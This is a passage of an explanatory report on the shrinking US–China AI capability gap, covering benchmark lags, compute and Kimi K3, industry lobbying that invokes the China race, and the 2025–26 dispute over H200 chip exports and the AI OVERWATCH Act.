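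Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the average gap at 10% to 15% over the year before June 2026, then at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October its estimate was about 3%, the figure that opens *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. The trend is probably real, since Epoch and CAISI also found a shorter lag by the summer. But a fall from 15% to 3% suggests that the American lead shrank by four-fifths, and neither Epoch nor CAISI found a reduction close to that size.

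### Downloads, use and compute

Chinese developers do best when measured by downloads. Chinese open models made up about 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the year to spring 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site. But that figure leaves out American models that can't be downloaded, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude. The same analysis finds Chinese models close to American ones in Chinese-language conversation, reading documents and making short videos, but less reliable in long programming jobs, where it forecasts that catching up will take another one to two years.

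Figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, have a similar problem. China Daily reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model there in the month to early October 2026, with about 85 trillion tokens, or nearly 3 trillion a day. OpenAI's own API was already handling about 20 trillion a day in March, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). Most companies that use OpenAI or Anthropic models buy them directly, so OpenRouter mainly records the choices of customers who compare providers.

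The compute gap is much larger than the gap in scores. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Those are two of the smaller Chinese developers, but Epoch's estimates for individual models show a similar gap. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, though this figure is speculative, and that training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, roughly an eleventh as many.

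The six-month gap is smaller than one might expect, given that Chinese developers have a tenth of the compute. They make up some of the difference by using efficient methods, reproducing ideas that American companies tried first, and training on American models' outputs. In April 2026 Epoch AI doubted that these measures could fully offset a tenfold disadvantage, and thought the gap in capability was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. Tang Jie of Zhipu had suggested that the gap might be widening.

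### Unreleased models, open models and cost

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had access to a model called Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the company did not announce it until April, and then gave it only to selected organisations. scaling01 estimates that it would score about 161 on the ECI. No Chinese model in Epoch's data had reached that level by mid-August, almost six months after Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but they have tended to release theirs quickly, so public scores probably understate the American lead.

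People also often treat the gap between open and closed models as the gap between China and the United States. Among open models alone, China was ahead. Google's open Gemma 4 scored 142 on the ECI in April 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released the same month, scored 151, although Gemma is far smaller.

Capability scores also don't measure cost, which is often what customers care about most. The price per token is a poor guide to cost because some models use many more tokens than others to do the same job. CAISI therefore compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on tasks that both could solve. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Its advantage is smaller than its reputation for low cost suggests.

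### Kimi K3 and the November releases

In July 2026, just after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, many people concluded that the American lead had nearly gone. With 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model so far. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described the American lead as "all but erased", and Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that it had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, thought Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that Chinese models lag by six to eight months.

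Kimi K3 beat every American model at designing web pages on Arena, the result Axios relied on, and came third on Artificial Analysis's index. Moonshot also published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, but beat Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model, on only 12. Moonshot's list included no tests of hacking or of working with very long documents, and little serious mathematics.

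Broader tests showed a larger gap. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on the ECI and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, a difference of 5.2 points, or 4.4 months. Kimi K3 did worst on hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. These tests were preliminary and covered only a few benchmarks.

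| Measure | Result for Kimi K3 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ECI score | 5.2 points, or 3%, below Claude Fable 5 | Epoch AI |
| Lag on the ECI, from early results | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Lag on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Arena rating, November | 39 points, or under 3%, below the leader; 22nd place | IT之家 |
| Simulated attack on a company network | Reached step 17 of 32 on average; the best American models reached 28.5 | UK AISI and CAISI |

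Kimi K3 shortened the lag from about six months in January to between four and five in July. The lag fell to weeks only on measures that favour web design and short coding tasks. Moonshot also ran short of compute and stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

By mid-September Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists them as the top two models on the ECI. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174, about six points above the trend since 2024.

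An American model first clearly beat Kimi K3's score in March, so by mid-November Kimi K3 was eight months behind. Newer Chinese models may have done better. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max entered Arena's separate ranking for agents that month in 18th place, but Moonshot's successor to Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, rated slightly below it in Arena's main ranking. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that export controls and a crackdown on copying might cause Chinese models to fall as much as nine months behind.

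Chinese developers may need longer to catch up than these lags suggest, because the lags measure how long ago American developers passed the current Chinese level. In July, the analyst scaling01 estimated that lag at about five months. The analyst also projected that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. Fable 5.2 is now about 13 points above Mythos Preview.

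## How companies use the race to seek lighter rules and public support

If the United States leads by only a few months, a company can describe almost any rule that slows it down as help for China. Many companies have made requests to government this way. They usually describe a Chinese threat, name an American rule or shortage as the obstacle to meeting it, and offer the policy they want as the remedy.

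### OpenAI's requests of March 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI (2025) responded to the White House's request for suggestions for its AI Action Plan. Chris Lehane, the company's vice president for global affairs, signed the submission. He warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and cited DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. By Transformer's count, OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times in the submission, including in every policy proposal. Four of the five proposals concerned domestic policy, and the other concerned export controls.

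| Subject | Threat from China | Obstacle at home | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Chinese developers will train on copyrighted work without restraint | Doubt over whether American law allows the same | Protect AI training as fair use |
| Data centres | Beijing can quickly direct money and energy into AI | Slow permits and too few power lines | Faster permits, waivers from environmental review, tax credits, loans and government guarantees |
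| State laws | China gains when American companies must follow rules that are hard to enforce against Chinese ones | 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year | A voluntary federal scheme that exempts its members from state rules on model security |
| Government purchasing | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration and military | Slow security approval | Quicker approval, and contracts for custom models trained on classified data |

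The copyright request has the most dramatic wording. OpenAI wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can use any data they like and American ones lose fair use, a doctrine in American law that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. But American companies could still buy licences, so the effect on the race would depend on what the licences cost. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies of their books, which did not noticeably set the company back.

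OpenAI has a better case on data centres. Every developer is short of compute, and OpenAI says a new transmission line can take ten years or more. Quicker permits would therefore help. The case for public money is weaker, because OpenAI also says investors have hundreds of billions of dollars ready for AI infrastructure. If so, the country is short of permits and power rather than money.

The 781 state bills were only proposals, few of which usually become law. Companies can reasonably object to many different sets of rules, but a single strict federal law would solve that problem as well as a lenient one. OpenAI wanted a voluntary scheme whose members would be exempt from some laws, and its example of such a law was California's SB 1047, a safety bill the governor had already vetoed.

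OpenAI says federal security approval takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector, and that there is no clear evidence the extra time protects government data any better. This complaint about government purchasing would make sense even if China had no AI industry. OpenAI would also have been one of the main sellers to the government.

The White House's Action Plan adopted much of this list. It called for faster data-centre projects, quicker government purchasing and pressure against state AI laws, but did not address copyright. OpenAI may have had little influence on the plan, since the administration already favoured deregulation and others made similar requests. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, found that infrastructure, federal override of state laws and export controls were common themes in the submissions.

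In its submission, Anthropic made the same kind of argument about energy. It warned that American developers might have to move overseas if they could not get enough power, and that authoritarian governments were already courting them (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models, which it said would keep the focus on national security.

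### From SB 1047 to a national law

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged Californians to contact their representatives. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of the risk of their use, so the China argument may not have been decisive. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

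The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements on Facebook and television in 2025 warning of a race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, said a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". In spring 2026 Kelly claimed that Chinese propaganda was trying to turn Americans against data centres, and that lawmakers who called for more regulation, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, were "walking right into it". The advertising did not win over the public, and in November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

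Congress came closest to overriding state laws in May 2025, when the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. According to Abiri, supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without the ban. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were promoting similar language again by November. They did not get it into the annual defence bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so the companies still needed Congress to override them.

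In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI would have to undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December, Smith still described American AI law as a patchwork in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), but thought the next Congress might agree on a federal standard.

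### Leading the Future

Investors and company executives also tried to influence who sat in Congress. In August 2025 they launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with about $100 million. Super PACs are political funds that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation and a single national standard, and promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

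A rival network, Public First, campaigns for stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money be spent on elections.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for the House in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a friendlier candidate.

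After that it became more cautious. Sledge calculates that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. The most the industry spent on a close race in November was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, so it is hard to tell from the results how much the AI money mattered. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million.

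Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. It had about $50 million in cash at the end of August and planned to spend millions promoting data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). WIRED reported in May that the group was paying social media influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, complained that the influencers had not disclosed the payments. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), published by the Chinese Communist Party newspaper's website, People's Daily Online, used WIRED's report to argue that the United States was exaggerating the Chinese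 threat, a conclusion in which the site has an obvious interest.

### Defence contracts and investment

Some companies use the race to win customers. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training models and sells to the Pentagon. He had also told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Private spending, at least, was much higher in the United States. Alex Karp, who heads the defence software company Palantir, has argued that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will.

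The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer reports that Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022 and that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The timing is consistent with the warnings having helped, but the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI, and Scale's contract came more than two years before the advertisement.

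Altman made a similar pitch in 2017. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, he warned people in American intelligence about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could keep up. One official later decided that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI got billions from Microsoft instead. Aschenbrenner has had more success turning the argument into an investment, and his hedge fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

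### Two studies of the argument

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages from the hearings into themes. Industry witnesses and senators kept returning to three ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies build AI that serves American values. Leach calls the last of these "AI nationalism". For example, Rijul Gupta, the head of the start-up DeepMedia, praised America's market-driven tradition and warned senators against "adopting the Chinese model approach" to regulation.

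The study shows that senators and executives talked about AI in similar ways. It cannot show that the senators got their ideas from the executives, because Leach did not measure what the senators believed beforehand. Leach also overstates industry's dominance of the hearings by saying that ten of the 16 witnesses came from industry. The study's own list has 21 names, of which eight are only from the technology industry and three are partly from it. Those three include the academics Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, who have both called for stricter rules.

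Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a country should give up safety oversight to win. This makes sense only if going faster produces a lasting lead, regulation slows developers down a lot, and the lead adds more to national security than the missing safeguards take away. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false.

Abiri disputes that the American lead will last, citing a performance gap with Chinese models that fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. It is hard to tell from these percentages how many months behind Chinese models are, and American models have stayed ahead. Even so, American developers must keep renewing their lead, so it is not the permanent advantage that might justify giving up oversight. Supporters of deregulation can reply that a few months of compliance work could erase such a short lead.

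It therefore matters how much regulation slows companies down. Abiri argues that good rules can speed companies up by reducing uncertainty, but much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, such as standards for cars. Carmakers plan years ahead, while AI developers release new models every few months, so the comparison may not hold. He is more convincing on security. If weak oversight lets criminals use AI for cyberattacks or terrorists use it to make biological weapons, a six-month lead over China offers little protection.

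Abiri also finds a milder version of the same thinking in Beijing. In 2023 China dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules for generative AI, apparently to help its developers. But it kept security assessments, strict content rules and a duty to register algorithms, so American companies are not competing with an unregulated industry.

### Telling strategy from belief

A company's claim can be both self-serving and true. OpenAI had an interest in telling the White House that America's lead was narrow, and it was right. Sincerity and self-interest are also hard to separate in this industry, because people who expect AI to decide which country dominates the world are unusually likely to start or join AI companies. Readers can still judge how much weight to give a company's claim by asking whether its request follows from the claim, whether the claim changes with the audience,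 and whether the company gives anything up by making it.

OpenAI's request for quicker power-line permits follows easily from its premise of a race with China. Its request for exemption from state safety rules follows only if those rules would delay developers enough to affect the race, and OpenAI did not estimate the delay. The same is true of the campaigns by Andreessen Horowitz and the American Edge Project. Anthropic's support for chip controls follows directly from its belief that compute is the main limit on China. Its support for safety rules is harder to reconcile with a desperate race, since they might slow American developers too. Amodei's answer is that denying China chips allows more time for safety, but this depends on the controls being effective.

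Meta has been inconsistent about China. In 2016 Zuckerberg went for a well-publicised jog around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government, and two years later he warned the Senate about Chinese competitors. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that a federal agency should license the most powerful models, but in 2025 asked it for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". He may have changed his mind, but the change also matched the politics of the new administration. Anthropic has adjusted its language too. Amodei's essays call for a coalition of democracies, whereas the company's 2025 submission endorsed the Trump administration's aim of strengthening "America's dominance". Amodei's basic claim that China must not develop powerful AI first has stayed the same.

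The influencer campaigns may involve a sharper contradiction. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found in November 2026 that more than 80 influencers had probably been paid to share articles favourable to the AI industry, some of which defended chip sales to China. One post named Build American AI as its sponsor. If that group also paid for the posts about chips, it was warning one audience about Chinese AI while encouraging another to support chip sales to China. But the evidence does not establish who paid for those posts.

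Few of these claims went against the speaker's financial interests. Every domestic request in OpenAI's submission would have saved it money or brought it business, and Scale and Palantir were advertising to their own customer. Donations do not prove sincerity either, because a donor may get the money back through favourable policy. That applies to Anthropic as well as to Andreessen Horowitz. Large developers such as Anthropic can often afford safety rules that smaller rivals cannot. Chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and cost it little, since it sells no chips.

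Anthropic stopped serving companies under Chinese control in 2025, a decision that Amodei said cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. That loss is better evidence that the company believes what it says about the race than any submission or advertisement, although the figure is the company's own and the policy also made it harder for Chinese rivals to learn from its models.

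## How both sides of the chip export dispute invoke the race

Companies that cite the race usually ask the government for money or fewer rules, and most of them could support one another's requests. On chip exports, however, people who all say they want to beat China want opposite policies. In the winter of 2025–26, Nvidia and David Sacks argued that the United States would win by selling AI chips to China, while Dario Amodei and several Republican committee chairs in the House argued that it would win by withholding them.

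### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation, stayed off limits. The H200 was still far better than the H20, the best AI chip Nvidia could sell to China until then. American export rules measure a chip's computing speed by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. By Nvidia's specifications the H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is:

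1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The H20 scores about 2,400 and a Blackwell B200 about 36,000. By this measure, an H200 scores six or seven times as high as an H20 and a little less than half as high as a B200.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, argued that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), which announced the new rule on 13 January. The rule took effect two days later. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, provided they were already on sale in the United States. That includes AMD's MI325X as well as the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security drops its presumption of denial only if the exporter certifies all of the following:

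| Condition | What the exporter certifies |
|---|---|
| Supply | No American customer will wait longer for any of its advanced chips, and factories will not divert capacity from chips for American users |
| Volume | China and Macau will receive at most half as much computing power, in that product, as American customers have received since it went on sale |
| Testing | A laboratory based in the United States, with no stake in the sale, will test samples from every shipment there |
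| Customers | The buyer is not a military or intelligence user, guards the chips, screens anyone who uses them remotely, and has named its remote users in China, Russia and six other places |

The volume limit is looser than it looks because it counts every chip sold since launch. If American customers had bought two million H200s by the date of an application, Nvidia could ship one million to China, even if those customers had since moved on to Blackwell. The supply condition looks impossible to meet to the letter while American developers are short of compute, so its effect depends heavily on how BIS interprets it. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had tried to give American buyers priority for chips through his GAIN Act. WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026) attributes the rule's core principles to that bill.

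BIS promises to check the certifications routinely. It can check sales figures fairly easily, but it will struggle to find out from Washington who is using a data centre in China. The laboratory tests don't help with that, because the rule only requires the laboratory to confirm the chip's speed, memory and similar specifications, although BIS described them in its press release as tests of "performance and security".

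One licence condition could greatly affect open-weight models. If a buyer rents out its computers, the buyer and its customers need BIS approval to share model weights trained on the chips with users not listed in the licence. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese start-up from training a model on rented H200s in China and publishing the weights without that approval.

The easier review applies only to chips that leave from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips for China have to come to America for testing before going on to China. On 14 January Trump put a 25% tariff on imports of the H200 and similar chips, exempting those that American data centres will use. The tariff lets the government collect the 25% share of each licensed sale that he had announced in December. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but taxing the chips on their way in has much the same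 effect.

Beijing also had doubts. In January, Chinese officials reportedly told technology companies to buy H200s only when necessary. Beijing wants a domestic chip industry, which needs customers.

### The argument against selling

Amodei gave the best-known version of the case against sales at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," he said in an interview that appears in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The comparison is about danger, but the argument behind it is mostly about time, and it has four premises:

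1. Chinese developers lack compute more than they lack talent or ideas.
2. China will not be able to make enough good chips itself for several years.
3. Chips sold to China would add to what its frontier developers have, instead of replacing chips they would get some other way.
4. Keeping China months further behind in those years is worth more to the United States than the sales.

The roughly tenfold gap in training compute is good evidence for the first premise, and H200s could close much of it. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If each H200 sustains 400 trillion operations a second, 100,000 of them could repeat that training in 19 days. This somewhat overstates what the chips could do, since a developer also needs compute for experiments and for serving customers. But the American lead was only about half a year, so other factors clearly matter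 too.

Amodei told Bloomberg that the United States was "many years ahead" of China in making chips, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026). Meituan has since trained a large model, LongCat 2.0, on Chinese hardware, but this does not show that enough of that hardware is available.

The weakest premise in January was that sales would add to China's compute. Chinese companies could already rent American chips in data centres abroad, and BIS did not set out to restrict such rentals until November. Some H200s might only have replaced rented chips, and a company that could rent Blackwells might not have wanted H200s. Still, a chip in a company's own data centre is more useful than a rented one, which the provider can switch off.

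The last premise depends mostly on how soon AGI will arrive.

The argument as a whole would be weaker if Chinese developers got plenty of American chips and remained as far behind as before, if they lost access and kept up anyway, or if Chinese factories started to produce chips of similar quality in similar numbers.

Republicans in Congress put more weight on the military. Brian Mast of Florida, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) that Nvidia wanted to sell "millions of advanced AI chips" to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent". The committee said the chips could be used for command and control, surveillance, cyber operations, nuclear weapons development and autonomous weapons. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, also stressed military modernisation and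 surveillance in that committee's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026).

This version does not require AGI to be near. But many military systems need far fewer chips than training a frontier model does, and a government can usually get a few thousand chips from smugglers or its own factories. Export controls are better suited to slowing large training runs than to keeping a determined army from getting any chips.

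Amodei had commercial reasons both to speak and to keep quiet. Semafor describes Nvidia as a major investor in Anthropic, so he was publicly calling a shareholder's business plans "crazy". But Anthropic also competes with the Chinese developers who would have used the H200s, and it benefits if factories make more chips for American data centres. Microsoft, which buys very large numbers of AI chips and endorsed Mast's bill to restrict the sales, has the same interests.

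### The argument for selling

Sacks's case for letting Chinese AI run on American chips, which Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, largely shared, also has four premises:

1. Chinese developers who can buy good American chips will keep writing their software for them.
2. Money that they spend on Nvidia's chips is money that Huawei does not get, so Huawei will improve more slowly.
3. Beijing will let its companies buy American chips in large numbers.
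4. Keeping China dependent is worth more than the computing power it gains in the meantime.

The claim about software is the best supported. Most AI programmers work with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving a large project to another maker's chips takes months of work. DeepSeek stayed with Nvidia even when it could get only the weakened H800. But each time the United States cut off access to better chips, Chinese companies had more reason to switch.

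It is less clear that sales would deprive Huawei of customers. Chinese factories can't make as many advanced chips as Chinese developers want, so Huawei can probably sell all the chips it gets even if Nvidia is selling there too. H200 sales would hurt Huawei much more once its production caught up with demand. Supporters of sales therefore have to believe that Huawei is, or soon will be, a serious competitor, while opponents have to believe that it will remain short of chips for years. Better figures on Chinese chip production would help settle the dispute.

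Evidence against the third premise appeared almost at once. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence. At the end of February 2026, Nvidia told investors that it had not yet earned any revenue from the small amounts of H200s Washington had approved for Chinese customers, and that it did not know whether China would let the chips in. Sales might still have grown later. But if Beijing decides how many American chips its companies may buy, it can let in enough to help its AI developers and still reserve plenty of customers for Huawei. China would then get most of the benefit while depending little on American chips.

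US policy reversals in 2025 also made dependence on American chips less attractive. Even a Chinese company that preferred Nvidia's chips had good reason to pay for a Chinese backup.

The case for sales would be stronger if Chinese developers with access to H200s abandoned projects to move their software to Huawei's chips, and if Huawei's revenue suffered. The case would fail if Huawei grew just as fast while H200s arrived in large numbers, because China would have gained both computing power and independence from US chips.

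Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake, and the administration stood to collect a quarter of the price of the chips. Sacks was not selling chips, but he defined victory in a way that made almost any sale look like progress. None of this makes their argument wrong, and the worry about Chinese independence is serious, but Nvidia would have wanted the sales whatever their effect on the race.

### The fight over the AI OVERWATCH Act

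Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, after Trump's announcement. The bill would require a licence for sales of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries. Reuters reported that it would also give his committee and the Senate Banking Committee 30 days to review each licence and potentially block it. His committee's members compared this to the process for arms sales, which Congress has reviewed since 1976. But Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a resolution of disapproval, partly because the president can veto one. If the chip bill worked the same way, it would help Congress publicise and delay sales more than control them.

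Both sides described their position as the way to win. In mid-January Mast's committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Arms Race against the Chinese Communist Party". A day after the tariff, about a dozen conservative influencers began attacking the bill on X, mostly arguing that it would make America lose.

Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* compared the posts, which came from accounts with up to 1.8 million followers. Eight mentioned winning, losing or dominating the AI race, and seven included the claim that the bill would strip Trump of power. Two contained the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners". Two also had the same unusual error, a lowercase L instead of the capital I in "AI", which people are much more likely to copy than to make independently.

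Several posts also wrongly presented the bill as a Democratic plot, although its author and all its cosponsors at the time were Republicans. Laura Loomer, an activist, called it "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight" and warned that Democrats could use it to approve chip sales to China, but the bill would let Congress block sales, not approve them. The complaint that it would reduce the president's freedom of action was fairer.

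Model Republic found no direct evidence that anyone paid for the posts. It noted that some of the accounts had taken part in earlier campaigns it linked to Influenceable, a firm that pays conservative influencers. Loomer has denied taking money for posts, and Nvidia and Influenceable did not answer Model Republic's questions. The shared wording makes it very likely that the influencers worked from common material, but an organisation could have sent them talking points without paying them. Model Republic's November findings about paid influencers make payment more plausible but do not prove it.

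On 15 January, Sacks shared a post claiming that Trump's opponents and former Obama and Biden officials were behind the bill, and singling out Amodei for hiring former Biden staff to promote it. Sacks commented "Correct", though he may have meant only the post's point about presidential authority. Mast answered that Sacks could advise the president to sell H200s if he wanted, but "I advise the opposite". Huang opposed the bill on different grounds, saying that the Commerce Department already enforced export controls and that one authority was enough.

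The campaign seems to have failed and may have backfired. A source told Reuters that the bill's chances had improved afterwards. On 21 January, the day after Amodei's interview, the committee approved the bill by a reported 42 votes to 2. By then its supporters included the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' lobbying arm and American Compass, a conservative economic policy group, which made it hard to present the bill as a project of the left.

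### From committee to the defence bill

The committee vote did not stop the H200 sales. To get the bill through both chambers, its supporters sought to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Banks got the measure into the Senate's version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that by September the two companies were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, warned that corporate profits might override national security. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Warren and other Senate Democrats also pressed Trump on the subject when he met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping that month. Prominent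 Democrats now supported a restriction that influencers had called a Democratic plot in January, when only Republicans had sponsored it. Some conservatives still objected. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argued for a defence bill that would not harm the American chip industry.

Nvidia lost its best-known advocate during the dispute. On 12 November the company announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member with immediate effect. Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive while the board looked for a successor.

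### The rule on rented chips

A few days later the administration turned to the data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese companies remote use of a significant amount of computing power. A data centre that starts providing such access after receiving its chips also needs a licence.

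The threshold is 12 million TPP, counted across all the sites in a linked network, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary. Converted into chips, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s

The rule's threshold is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. If each H200 sustained 400 trillion operations a second, 760 of them would take more than seven months to train a model the size of Kimi K2.5. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough chips to run a modest service without triggering the rule, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

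Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that social networks and online shops use to choose what to show people. It also adds a licence requirement, with an exception for American companies, for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

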